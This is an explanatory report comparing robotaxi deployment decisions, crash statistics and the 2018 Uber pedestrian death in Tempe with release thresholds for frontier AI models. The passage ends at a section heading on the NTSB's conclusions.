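# What robotaxi deployment decisions and setbacks teach about release thresholds for frontier AI models

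## What does it mean for a robotaxi or an AI model to be ready for release?

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire while software drives. In most of the US cities that have a robotaxi service, nobody sits behind the wheel. Before running such a service, a company must decide that its software is safe enough to drive among people who never agreed to take part in a test. Developers of the most capable AI models face a similar decision. Both must judge a system that they cannot test in every situation it will encounter, and both work under commercial pressure. Robotaxi companies have been making their decisions on public streets for about a decade, and some of those decisions went badly enough that investigators later reconstructed them in detail.

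### Who is driving

Many ordinary cars can steer and brake by themselves for long stretches, but they are not robotaxis, because a person is still responsible for the driving. SAE International, the engineers' association whose scale the industry and regulators use, sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5. According to its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), "you are driving" up to Level 2, even with your feet off the pedals, and "you are not driving" from Level 3 up, even if you are sitting in the driver's seat.

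A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human has to watch the road throughout. Tesla sells car owners a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Regulators call a system at Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, defines this in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3, a human may still have to take over when the car signals. Robotaxi companies are aiming at Level 4, where the car doesn't need a human to take over as long as it stays within set limits, and anyone aboard is a passenger. Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions, remains an ambition.

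The level describes the role the designers gave the human, not how well the human performs it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on. That person is neglecting the job of driver but still has it. NHTSA counts an unfinished system as an automated driving system if its maker intends it to become one, whether or not there is a safety driver at the wheel who must take over when the system errs. So a test car can count as "automated" under NHTSA's definition while its safety depends almost entirely on the safety driver's attention.

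A robotaxi's operational design domain is the set of roads, places, speeds and weather for which its developer has approved it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels of automation, treats the level and the domain together as a promise that the developer makes to the public. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial service, requires a company to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the domain it has disclosed. A robotaxi can therefore be ready only for particular places and conditions. Good results on wide, dry suburban streets are little evidence of how it will perform on a freeway in the rain.

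### From the test track to paid rides

Companies usually test robotaxi software first in simulation and on closed tracks, where engineers can stage a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van as often as they like. California long required such testing by law. The version of *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.18* that preceded the state's 2026 revision barred companies from public roads until they had tested under controlled conditions resembling each intended operating domain.

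California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages on public streets that follow track testing: testing with a safety driver, then driverless testing, then an application for commercial service. For passenger cars, the state now asks for 50,000 miles at each of the two testing stages and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

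After receiving a permit, a company must amend it for seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days on which the cars run, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). For a passenger car, an amendment requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles across the new domain.

In California, deployment starts when members of the public who do not work for the company use the car, or when the company charges for the service. A car with an empty driver's seat and two employees in the back can still count as a test, although the risk to pedestrians is the same whether the trip is classed as testing or deployment.

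Waymo, the largest US operator, follows the same sequence with some extra steps. In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo announced in November 2025 that driverless operation in Houston would begin within weeks. It took its first Houston riders from an interest list in February 2026 and opened the service to anyone with the app on August 20. The sequence took about nine months in Houston but only a little over three in San Diego. On July 8, Waymo was about to start driverless rides in San Diego for employees only. By September 2 it was gradually letting in the public, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and on October 14 it opened the service there to everyone.

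Waymo says it compares the software's driving in each new city with an established baseline, adjusts for local peculiarities, and finds fewer of these each time. This explanation is plausible, since the car has already handled elsewhere most of what it must handle in San Diego. But a company that had merely become more confident would also shorten its intervals, so an outsider cannot tell from the pace alone which explanation is right.

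Besides expanding to new areas, robotaxi companies also expand to new types of road and new vehicle models. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways, which it described as the final step before offering freeway routes to riders. New vehicle models also start at an earlier stage. Waymo began driving its Hyundai cars with a specialist aboard when other models were already carrying passengers without one. A robotaxi company therefore makes release decisions continually, and the first launch is the most visible.

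Driverless cars still get human help through remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise a car that is unsure of its surroundings. Waymo's remote staff can confirm what the car is seeing and supply extra information while the software keeps driving. In some other services, remote staff can steer the car.

### Who can say no

Four public agencies come up repeatedly in the American cases. NHTSA handles vehicle defects. It does not approve cars before they go on the road, but if it finds a safety defect, it can act to have the vehicles fixed or taken off public roads. It usually does this through a recall, which for a robotaxi may be a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and publishes findings and recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing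 and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that the commission's requirements apply separately from the DMV's.

Other states require less. Kothari's InsideEVs article *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* attributes Tesla's concentration in Texas and Florida to the smaller number of regulatory obstacles there. Where a state requires little and the federal agency acts mainly after something has gone wrong, the decision to release rests largely with the company, so its internal criteria matter a great deal.

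### What it means to release an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. "General-purpose" means that the same model may write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer on a user's behalf, often for people its developer knows nothing about. The developer can forbid certain uses and build filters against them, but these limits are less clear-cut than a robotaxi's operating domain, which includes a boundary drawn on a map.

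Release takes several forms, and they differ in how many people can reach the model and in whether the developer can change its mind.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and software | Monitor, restrict or stop all use |
| Limited access | Chosen customers, testers or public agencies | Monitor use, add safeguards, withdraw access |
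| General access | Anyone who signs up, through an app or a connection for programmers | The same, across a far larger and less known group |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Publish a better version; existing copies stay in circulation |

A robotaxi operator can order its whole fleet to pull over, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on servers it controls. But the developer can't switch off copies that other people run after the model's weights, the numbers set during training, become public. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines and train away its safeguards.

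A developer may go through these forms in order or skip some. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, with checks between them. Waymo, for example, opened its service first to employees, then to people on an interest list, and then to the general public.

The parallel between robotaxis and AI models is weakest for internal use. A company testing a car on a public street puts strangers at risk from the first mile. A developer using a new model internally may put nobody outside the company at risk, although that depends on what the model can do and what it can connect to.

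### Three kinds of release threshold

A release threshold is the condition that a system, or a new version of it, has to meet before a company puts it into use. These conditions are of more than one type, though companies talk about them as if they were all the same.

Some thresholds are measured results. A company might require that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable roads, which is known as the human benchmark. An AI developer might require that a model score below some level on a test of whether it can help a novice make a weapon. Outsiders can check such results, at least in principle, but a result is useful only to the extent that it reflects the risk of harm. California's 50,000-mile threshold, for example, measures experience, but a car could drive that far badly. The state therefore also collects the preceding year's records of crashes, hard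 braking and stranded vehicles, and leaves officials to assess them.

Waymo's first public launch shows how indirect a measurement can be. The company opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix on October 8, 2020. That month, a paper announced in Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* reported road data from 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in the car and 65,000 miles without one. A human was ready to step in for about 99 percent of the measured driving. To estimate how the cars would have performed alone, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operators had not intervened. The results therefore depended partly on the cars and partly on the simulation's model of how people behave.

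A company can also set its threshold as a process, by committing to finish a given set of analyses, tests and reviews before launch. A safety case is the most developed version of this. A safety case in California must cover five areas, including functional safety (what happens when a component breaks) and the safety of the intended function (what happens when every component works but the design itself is inadequate). DMV staff may bring in outside experts to review it. This process can uncover a hazard before it injures anyone, which crash statistics cannot do. But a company can complete every step and still reason badly at one of them.

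Finally, a threshold may be a judgement by named people. In 2020 Waymo said it set performance criteria for a particular operating environment, then used all its methods to determine whether the software was ready "without creating any unreasonable risks to safety". An internal Safety Board resolved safety issues and approved new activities. Federal law on vehicle defects also depends on whether a risk is "unreasonable". No formula determines this, so somebody has to decide how much residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, the public should bear. People can consider evidence that no metric anticipated, but a launch date can also influence them, so it matters who they are, whom they answer to and whether they have ever refused approval.

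Most decisions mix the three, as Waymo's did. AI developers also mix them in published policies called safety frameworks, which tie a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards. Mixing them can hide which one actually determined the decision. A firm may publish an impressive crash rate but launch because an executive is confident, or it may file a long safety case whose central claim nobody has measured.

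### Four companies and one question

Uber's self-driving unit, Uber ATG, halted public testing after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber agreed to sell the unit to the developer Aurora in December 2020. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, lost its California driverless permits after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and was operating in 14 cities by early September. In California alone, it was giving about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Tesla began with 10 to 12 supervised cars in June 2025 and now has more than 1,300, according to a crowd-sourced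 count in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

The mileage in that last headline is Tesla's own figure, announced on December 2, 2026, and Tesla did not make clear whether it includes supervised driving. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have drivers supervising them, so the gap between 10 million miles and 270 million may understate the difference in driverless experience.

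In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA argued that self-driving cars and language models both rely on statistical guesswork and fail in ways that are hard to predict. The adviser complained that the United States was not yet regulating AI in vehicles, and wanted agencies to set operating boundaries and issue permits for systems that use AI in general. The adviser also wrote that a language model might produce nonsense, whereas a car could kill. That contrast has weakened now that models run code and act on other people's computers, so the comparison now deserves a closer look. The question is whether the conditions these four companies set for release would have caught the failures that followed and, where they would not, whether AI developers are relying on similar conditions.

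## How many miles would show that a robotaxi is safe enough?

The most direct way to show that a robotaxi is safe is to drive it many miles and count what goes wrong. The rarer the event, the more miles this takes. Injuries are common enough for a large fleet to measure, but deaths are so rare that no company could drive enough miles to measure them before carrying its first passenger.

### What a clean record proves

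Suppose a driving system has the same small chance, r, of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − r, and its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n. When r is tiny, this is very close to e^(−rn).

A company that wants to claim with 95% confidence that its true rate is below r needs a clean record so long that a system with rate r would have only a 5% chance of matching it by luck:

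exp(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the US research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

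The 275 million miles is a minimum, because a single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Meeting either requirement would show only that a company's cars were no worse than the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that a system is 20% safer than humans. Driving that far would take the same 100 cars about 500 years. For a system that is 5% safer, the company would need 215 billion miles, because a smaller difference takes more driving to distinguish from chance.

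Showing that a robotaxi is safe enough takes far fewer miles for common events. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a robotaxi matches that rate.

### Why the miles come too late

A company can't realistically meet the standard for deaths before launch, because accumulating hundreds of millions of driverless miles requires running a large driverless fleet on public roads, which is what the test was supposed to justify. Miles with a safety driver are not a substitute, because the driver prevents some of the crashes that the company needs to count. Waymo had 65,000 driverless miles to support its 2020 launch, less than one four-thousandth of the 275 million the standard requires.

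Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to supplement road driving with simulation, staged scenarios and pilot programs. They warned that some uncertainty would remain even then, and recommended rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

Software updates cause a further problem, because the derivation assumed that r was the same in every mile and a new version may have a different r. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, or roughly 16 million a month. If the whole fleet ran a new version for a month without a death, that month alone would show only that the new version's rate was below about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, some 17 times the human rate.

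Miles driven before an update still have some value, since most of the system usually carries over from one version to the next. But to rely on them, the company has to argue that the update didn't make anything important worse. That requires engineering evidence about the change, which no amount of old mileage can replace.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo now has enough driverless miles to provide substantial evidence about injuries, and it publishes comparisons of its crash rates with the human benchmark. The crash counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

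| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes: Waymo / expected of humans | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 / 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 / 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 / 58 | 95% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15% of the benchmark. Even 15% would be a large improvement on human drivers.

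To build the benchmark, Waymo takes police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because human injury-crash rates vary so much by location. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would make the cars look safer than they are in one city and less safe in the other. The method can't correct for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages, and it can't show how the cars compare with human drivers in snow, which is rare in all of these cities.

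Waymo also adjusts for crashes that people never report. It assumes that the police don't hear about 32% of human injury crashes, which raises the human count by almost half. This correction comes from national data and may not fit every city, but without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this analysis in peer-reviewed journals. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, sorted the crashes from 56.7 million miles into 11 types. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%, and no crash type showed a statistically significant increase over the benchmark.

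The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined robotaxi companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), almost the same reduction as Waymo itself reported.

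The two analyses agree less in San Francisco. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% there, whereas Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its largest in any of the three cities where it has driven most. This may be partly because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the IIHS result might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. If San Franciscans report unusually few of their minor crashes, the human rate there would look too low. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

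Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare its cars with human drivers on liability claims, which other people make when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's rate of property damage claims was 76% lower, and it had no bodily injury claims. By the 3/r rule, zero injury claims over that distance shows only that the true rate is below about 0.8 per million miles. A later study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

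### What the critics dispute

Waymo wrote much of this evidence, which is a reason for caution. The company replies that its crash counts come from reports it must file under the Standing General Order, the federal rule on reporting automated-driving crashes, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The IIHS study strengthens this reply, though IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and written descriptions of crashes.

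The companies' descriptions of crashes can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort robotaxi companies' crash reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the company's narrative. Jang therefore used the contact data to study rear-end crashes, and the result still favored the robotaxis. In those crashes, robotaxis struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

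Another objection is that Waymo's totals pool many versions of its software. The company answers that recent miles dominate the total and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' products when they study a technology such as automatic braking. Waymo's reported safety benefit has also not steadily declined. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported an 83% reduction in airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's explanatory notes give 71% at 71 million miles, and the current figure is 82%, although the cities and methods have changed.

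That is good evidence about the average version, but it doesn't show whether the latest one is as safe. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would need at least 12 million miles on the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with 95% confidence. Driving that far would take the entire fleet most of a month. If an update doubled the much lower rate of serious injuries, the same test would take more than 700 million miles, or nearly four years at the pace of early 2026. Waymo approves new software through a separate process and describes the crash record as a check on that process after deployment, rather than treating it as a release threshold.

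Deaths remain the largest gap in the statistics. At the national rate RAND used, 271 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths on average, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would barely establish a lower death rate with 95% confidence. Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injuries and says it doesn't yet have enough miles to report them separately. It instead cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging but depend on how realistic the simulations are.

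Critics also object to the comparison group. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA called the human bar "way too low". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on existing traffic. That is a reasonable way to estimate public benefit, but it doesn't show that the cars outperform a sober, attentive driver. Nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone. The Swiss Re work also made a somewhat tougher comparison, with human drivers in newer cars, many of which have automatic safety features. The reductions hardly changed, at 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims.

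*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with professional drivers, in this case people driving for ride-hail services. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, and Cruise had a significantly higher one. The samples were small, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but the difference suggests that one company's record shouldn't be treated as evidence about driverless cars in general.

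Robotaxis also spend a lot of time empty, with nobody inside to injure. Jang looked at crashes above a minimum level of severity and found that someone was hurt in 66% of crashes involving human drivers but 28% of those involving driverless cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers aboard, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. That estimate comes from 167 driverless crashes, and trips with passengers may differ from empty trips in route and speed. The effect is still large enough that injury counts probably overstate how well the software drives. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes, also 82%, is better evidence of driving skill because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

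I find none of these objections strong enough to overturn the main result for ordinary city streets.

That result applies to a limited set of roads. Analysts cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the published comparison excludes freeways.

### What fourteen crashes can show

Tesla's early record is a much smaller sample. Press estimates put it at 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or about one per 57,000 miles. For most of those miles, the car carried a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who could stop it. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% range for the true average count is about 7.7 to 23.5. That is between one crash per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000.

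This range accounts only for random variation in the count. The mileage is also an estimate because, according to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. If Tesla's cars had actually driven a million miles, every figure would improve by a quarter.

Tesla's rate of 17.5 crashes per million miles isn't directly comparable to the 4.06 that IIHS calculated for human drivers, so it doesn't show that the robotaxis crashed four times as often. The human rate includes only crashes in police records, and drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Robotaxi companies have to report far more. Until a 2025 amendment to the Standing General Order, a car that scraped its underside while entering a parking lot counted as a crash. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each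 vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

Changing which crashes count can reverse the conclusion about Tesla. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22% of the robotaxi crashes they reviewed were serious enough for a person to have reported. If the same share applied to Tesla, about 3 of its 14 crashes would count, and its rate would be 3.8 per million miles, slightly lower than the human rate. If half counted, its rate would be 8.8, about twice the human rate, though the 95% range of 3.5 to 18 would just include the human rate. Tesla's true share is probably above 22%, because its service began in June 2025 and the amended order requires fewer reports of trivial contact.

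Other common measures of severity have similar problems. Counting only crashes after which a vehicle was towed doesn't reliably exclude minor ones, because companies tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving autonomously, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though the robotaxi was usually stationary when it was hit.

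Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers can also mislead if they mix units. National statistics for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company's reports count its own vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first makes the robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

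Judging Tesla's early robotaxis fairly would require their actual mileage and enough detail about each of the 14 crashes to hold the cars to the same standard as human drivers.

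## Why did an Uber test car kill a pedestrian in 2018?

Crash statistics can test a robotaxi service once its cars drive alone in large numbers, but Uber ATG never reached that stage. Its cars were still in the first stage of road testing, with a safety driver at the wheel, when one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. Nobody expects the software to be safe that early. The justification for testing it on public roads is that a person will catch its mistakes, and Uber had done little to find out whether its safety drivers could.

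### From San Francisco to Arizona

Uber launched self-driving cars in San Francisco on December 14, 2016, and state regulators objected the same day because it had no testing permit (Reuters, *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). A permit cost $150, and 20 companies already had one. Permit holders had to report crashes and how often a human took over from the software. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's program, said the cars didn't need a permit because two technicians sat in the front seats at all times (AutoRacing1, *Uber Refuses To Halt Its Self-Driving Cars In San Francisco*). A week later, the California DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles, and Uber took them off the road (Thanawala, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*, 2016).

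Uber later returned to San Francisco, but the Phoenix area became its main testing ground. A company document quoted in Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* cited the area's "favorable regulatory environment, favorable weather conditions". Arizona did not require an application from companies that kept a person in the car. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the oversight committee the governor set up in 2015 met only twice, and investigators learned that the state had collected no safety information from the companies.

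A California-style permit might not have prevented the crash. California required trained safety drivers who actively monitored the car, as Uber's own rules largely did already. The permit would at least have made the number of takeovers in Arizona public.

### What Uber measured before the crash

Uber tracked how many miles its test cars drove between all human interventions, between interventions that averted possible harm, and between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking (IBTimes UK, *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*). In one week of March 2017, its safety drivers took over every 0.8 miles on average (Morris, 2017). A year later, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles in California (Wakabayashi, 2018, *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*).

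The comparison with Waymo is rough because companies count interventions differently and a cautious company may intervene more often. But a more than 400-fold gap is probably too large for differences in counting to explain. Uber nevertheless aimed to offer driverless rides to the public by the end of 2018 (The Verge's *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday’s fatal crash*).

The crash record looked better than the intervention record. The NTSB's full report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, the fleet drove about 560,000 miles there without a death. By the 3/r rule, that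 record shows only that the death rate, with safety drivers aboard, was below about 500 times the human average.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager at Uber, emailed executives to warn that the cars were routinely in accidents and that the company rarely fired operators for bad driving. The Information, a technology news site, published the email in December 2018.

Uber had no consistent release threshold for its test software. After the crash, an internal audit recommended that the company "consistently require" software to pass offline and test-track trials before it went on the road, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. It also recommended guidelines on how, when and where to use public roads. Uber ATG had engineers working on the safety of the technology, but it had no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks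 of road testing. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also responsible for assessing those risks.

### From two people to one

Until the fall of 2017, each car carried a safety driver and a second employee, who noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter and gave both jobs to the safety driver. Uber told investigators the change was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. Less than a year before the change, it had said it didn't need a permit because two people sat in the front seats. Other companies, including Cruise, still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

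The second employee's job was to take notes, but they also watched the road and could see what the safety driver was doing. Without a second employee, the safety driver also had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was traveling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road at 9:58 p.m. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a spot with no crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away.

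| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Travel along the next lane or stay still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
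| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be directly in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and past positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. It couldn't calculate speed without past positions, so it usually treated the object as stationary. If the classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Neither prediction fit someone walking steadily across the road.

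The car's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even a correct label would have helped only partly, because the software didn't treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if its label for the person stayed the same. Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on test drives.

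At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the unknown object. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that this would no longer work and that a collision was imminent. It then took no action for one second, because Uber's engineers had designed it to wait that long whenever avoiding a collision required hard braking. They worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that weren't there, so the delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the safety driver time to take over. The system gave no warning when the delay began.

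When the second was up, the software would brake hard only if the maximum braking it was allowed, about 70% of the force of gravity, could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm, slow down gently, and leave the safety driver to take over. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have saved the pedestrian, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. The car needed more than a second to reach its maximum permitted braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking immediately under that limit, it would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. The larger failure came earlier, when the software tracked her for more than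 four seconds without recognizing that she was crossing.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with factory-installed automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

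Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the situation on a track with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

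Uber had good technical reasons not to run its system and Volvo's together as they were, but it replaced Volvo's with one that was worse at stopping for pedestrians. The conflict was also solvable, and by December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.

### Why the safety driver didn't stop the car

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, according to records from the streaming services. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterward. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

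Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and shipping. It tends to get worse as the automation improves, because people who see fewer failures have less reason to expect one. Better software can therefore make the human backup in a test program less attentive.

Uber's software didn't have to be very good for this to happen. The car passed the same stretch of road twice in about 23.5 minutes. At that pace, a car that met the target of 13 miles between human interventions would need one about every 27 minutes. The safety driver had already completed the loop 73 times in self-driving mode.

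Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. If safety drivers catch 99% of these mistakes, the company can expect one crash every million miles. If they catch only two-thirds, it can expect one every 30,000 miles. The software is identical in both cases, so a company that hasn't measured how often its safety drivers miss these mistakes doesn't know how dangerous its testing is.

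Uber could have measured how often its safety drivers were distracted. Using footage from a driver-facing camera that Uber had installed, the NTSB found that the driver spent 34% of the time looking down toward her phone while the car was moving on public roads that night. Supervisors rarely reviewed such footage, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy. Uber kept no record of how many checks it had made, so the share of checked drivers who broke the policy is unknown. Its written penalty for using a phone at the wheel was dismissal, but it dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the others.

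Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed this safety driver's footage. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had posters telling its safety drivers not to use their phones, and it required them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but it seldom checked whether they followed these rules. The same question of whether anyone checks the human supervisors arises for Tesla's safety monitors and for people who approve the actions of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer.

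### What the NTSB concluded

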